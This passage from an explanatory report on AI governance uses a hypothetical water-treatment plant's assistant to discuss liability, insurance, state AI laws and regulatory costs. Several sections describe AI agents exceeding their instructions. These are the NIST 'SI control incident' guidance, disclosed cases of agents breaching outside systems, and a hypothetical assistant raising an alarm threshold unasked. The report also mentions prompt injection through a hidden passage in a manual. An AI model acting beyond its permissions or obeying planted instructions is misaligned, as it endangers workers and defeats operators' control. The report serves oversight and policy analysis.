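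President Trump turned the government's position into general policy on June 5. Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system that the military depends on, block its use, or materially alter it without the government's approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, although agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that most observers read the rule on contracts as a response to Anthropic.

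The courts have disagreed. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation of Anthropic, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25 an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

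The government's concern about dependence is reasonable. An army can't plan around a tool that its supplier might switch off during a war, and many people would rather have elected officials than a company's lawyers decide how weapons work. Anthropic's defenders can answer that a manufacturer may know best where its product is unreliable, and that buyers are free to go elsewhere. They can also point out that Congress hasn't yet passed the Senate's rules on autonomous weapons, so a vendor's terms may be the most specific limits that exist. But the designation went well beyond declining to buy. It penalised the company for offering limited terms, which may discourage other vendors from setting limits.

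Vendor limits are therefore strongest against customers with little bargaining power, such as water plants. If a vendor prohibited using its model for chlorine dosing, a plant's owner would probably comply. But the vendor might never find out if the owner didn't, particularly with a downloaded model. The vendor can also withdraw a model or change its terms, and the plant, unlike the Pentagon, lacks the bargaining power to resist. The monthly day without the assistant, proposed earlier, is an easy way to prepare for that.

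### Liability and insurance

Under liability rules, the companies involved choose their own precautions and pay if someone gets hurt. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, is due to apply to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must show that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. A court can presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim looks likely.

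Suppose an assistant gives the wrong pressure for a chlorine line, "10 bar", and the line bursts and burns a technician. She could make a claim under the EU's Product Liability Directive against the company that built the assistant. The plant couldn't use the directive to recover the cost of a damaged pump, because only individuals can claim, and the directive doesn't cover property used exclusively for business.

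It is unsettled whether the technician could claim for the assistant's wrong answer, because the directive's introductory text states that information is not a product. In *Krone*, a 2021 case under the old directive, a reader suffered a skin reaction after a newspaper column said to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that the newspaper was not a defective product. The assistant's maker would argue that "10 bar" is also bad information, while the technician would argue that the software malfunctioned. She has the better argument if the guard let through a figure it was designed to block, but a weaker one if the assistant merely wrote a false sentence. A separate EU proposal would have made claims based on fault easier, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

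Liability can improve safety before anyone is hurt, but only if the company could afford to pay. Suppose a guard would cost a supplier \$20,000 a year and cut the yearly chance of a \$2 million injury from 3% to 1%. The guard reduces the expected loss by

$$(0.03 - 0.01) \times \$2{,}000{,}000 = \$40{,}000$$

so a supplier that expects to pay for the injury should buy it. But a start-up with only \$500,000 can't lose more than that. To the start-up, the guard is worth just \$10,000 a year, and it has a financial reason to do without.

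Insurance can correct this. An insurer that would have to pay the whole \$2 million could insist on the guard or charge more without it. Some insurers are trying to avoid the risk instead. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI from certain policies. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, has offered optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Insurers particularly worry that one fault in a popular model could produce thousands of claims at once, as it would if forty water plants relied on the same assistant.

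The exclusions are optional, and some insurers sell cover designed for AI, as Munich Re has since 2018. The water plant's owner should still read the policy closely, because a broad exclusion might apply to an accident whose only link to AI was one sentence in a maintenance procedure. An insurer willing to cover the plant would want to know how often the assistant makes dangerous errors, and few plants could provide that figure.

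### Incident reports and voluntary guidance

On October 16, 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that exceed their instructions. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but can also apply to those that deploy them. The agencies advise organisations to expect agents to find weaknesses in their controls, to preserve evidence after an incident, and not to restart until they have checked that the repaired controls would have caught the incident.

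The central term is "SI control incident", where SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. Such an incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the operator's limits. An attacker's instructions count as instructions, so the definition excludes prompt injection.

That exclusion matters at the water plant. If the assistant raised an alarm threshold without being instructed to, the event would qualify. If it did so because of a hidden passage in a manual, the event would be an ordinary cyber security incident, which has separate reporting rules. If the assistant gave a technician the wrong pressure limit, the event would fit neither category, even though this might be the only one of the three cases in which someone was hurt.

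*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar commentary by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, criticises the NIST practices for leaving out outsiders affected by agents. It counts roughly 30 cases that four AI companies disclosed between July and October 2026, about half of which reached an outside party. Affected systems included Australia's Medicare portal and US State Department forms. None of the affected organisations was training or testing an agent at the time, so none belonged to the NIST document's main audience.

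The criticism is only partly fair. Under the practices, AI companies should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those that were not the final target, and share timelines and transcripts. The practices offer much less to an organisation that receives such a notice, and because they are voluntary, the notice may never arrive. Mitiga sells help with security incidents and benefits from the alarm, but its co-founder's examples of delay are worrying. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach there, and Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies. Our water plant deletes the assistant's conversations after 90 days. A notice on day 84 would leave six days to save the evidence, and a notice after four months would come too late. Keeping the logs for a year would allow more time and cost very little.

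NIST's next guidance may suit the plant better. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency plans to update its main incident-response guide and may add a section on misuse and malfunction, because a system can be technically secure and still cause harm by giving a wrong answer. The Senate's draft defence act would create a register of failures and near misses in military AI. Neither measure would catch an error that nobody recognises, such as a false limit in a signed procedure.

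Voluntary guidance changes little at organisations that don't read it, but it can still affect them indirectly. National Law Review expects the October practices to become a benchmark for whether a company behaved reasonably, and their definitions to appear in contracts, insurers' questionnaires and lawsuits. If a chlorine accident led to a negligence claim, the owner might have to explain why the assistant had permissions that the allied agencies advise against, which gives owners a reason to review those permissions beforehand.

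### Why laws on AI developers leave most deployments alone

The best-known American AI laws apply to the companies that build the most powerful models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it covers developers with more than \$500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report incidents, and allows fines of up to \$1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, beginning in 2028.

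These laws would hardly affect the water plant, because both the plant and the small company that built its assistant are far below the revenue threshold. The laws also focus on extreme harm. California's defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over \$1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A burst chlorine line that injures one technician falls far short of that definition.

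A more basic reason is that a developer can test whether its model helps people make weapons or tries to escape human control, but it doesn't know that a particular plant keeps last year's manual in the document store, or that the plant's assistant can both read emails from strangers and order work. The plant and its supplier make those choices, and a developer could comply fully with all three laws even if they chose badly.

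The laws still help indirectly. Published frameworks and audits would give buyers better information than a sales presentation does, and an incident report might reveal a flaw in a model that many plants use. But lawmakers who want to influence what happens at the plant have to regulate waterworks or their suppliers.

### The case against regulation

Critics of regulation point first to its cost, which falls hardest on small organisations. Suppose the assistant saves each of the six technicians two hours a week, and an hour costs \$50. Over 50 working weeks, the plant saves \$30,000. If a new law required a \$60,000 assessment, the plant would need two years to earn that back. A company with forty similar plants that could share one assessment would need less than three weeks. The small plant might reasonably give up the assistant, and its technicians would go back to searching paper manuals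 and making mistakes when they are in a hurry.

The EU has accepted part of this argument and, according to Cooley, has extended some of its relief for small companies to somewhat larger ones. The argument is much weaker for a model that sets the chlorine dose, because \$60,000 is small compared with the harm to a town. But the argument is a good reason to exempt tools that find documents, as the Commission's draft guidelines mostly do, even if regulation then misses a few false pressure limits.

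Rules can also be out of date before they apply. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, and the EU's lawmakers later had to add a chapter on general-purpose models. The duties for infrastructure will take effect more than six years after the proposal. By then, a rule specifying how to test a 2021 model would be useless, but a rule that the dosing pump must have a fixed limit that no AI can alter would still be useful. The critics are right about detailed technical rules, but less so about rules for the equipment and permissions around a model.

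Regulators most often underestimate the objection that people will use something else. If the approved assistant disappears, or becomes so slow and restricted that nobody likes it, a technician can photograph a pump's data plate with his own phone and ask a public chatbot. He then has no guard to block an unsupported figure and no link to the right manual. The plant's information has gone to a company it has no contract with, and the plant has no log of what he asked, so it would appear to have stopped using AI.

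The Pentagon's software instruction prohibits putting non-public information into unapproved AI services. But an employer can't easily see what people type into their own phones, and a ban may mainly lead them to stop mentioning it. Giving staff an approved tool that is good enough to use is likely to work better. The nuclear regulator has given its employees one, called SimplifAI. At the water plant, the owner could ask the technicians which questions they still take to their phones, without threatening to punish anyone. If they all say that the approved assistant can't read photographs of gauges, the owner can either test and add that feature or post the correct readings next to each pump.
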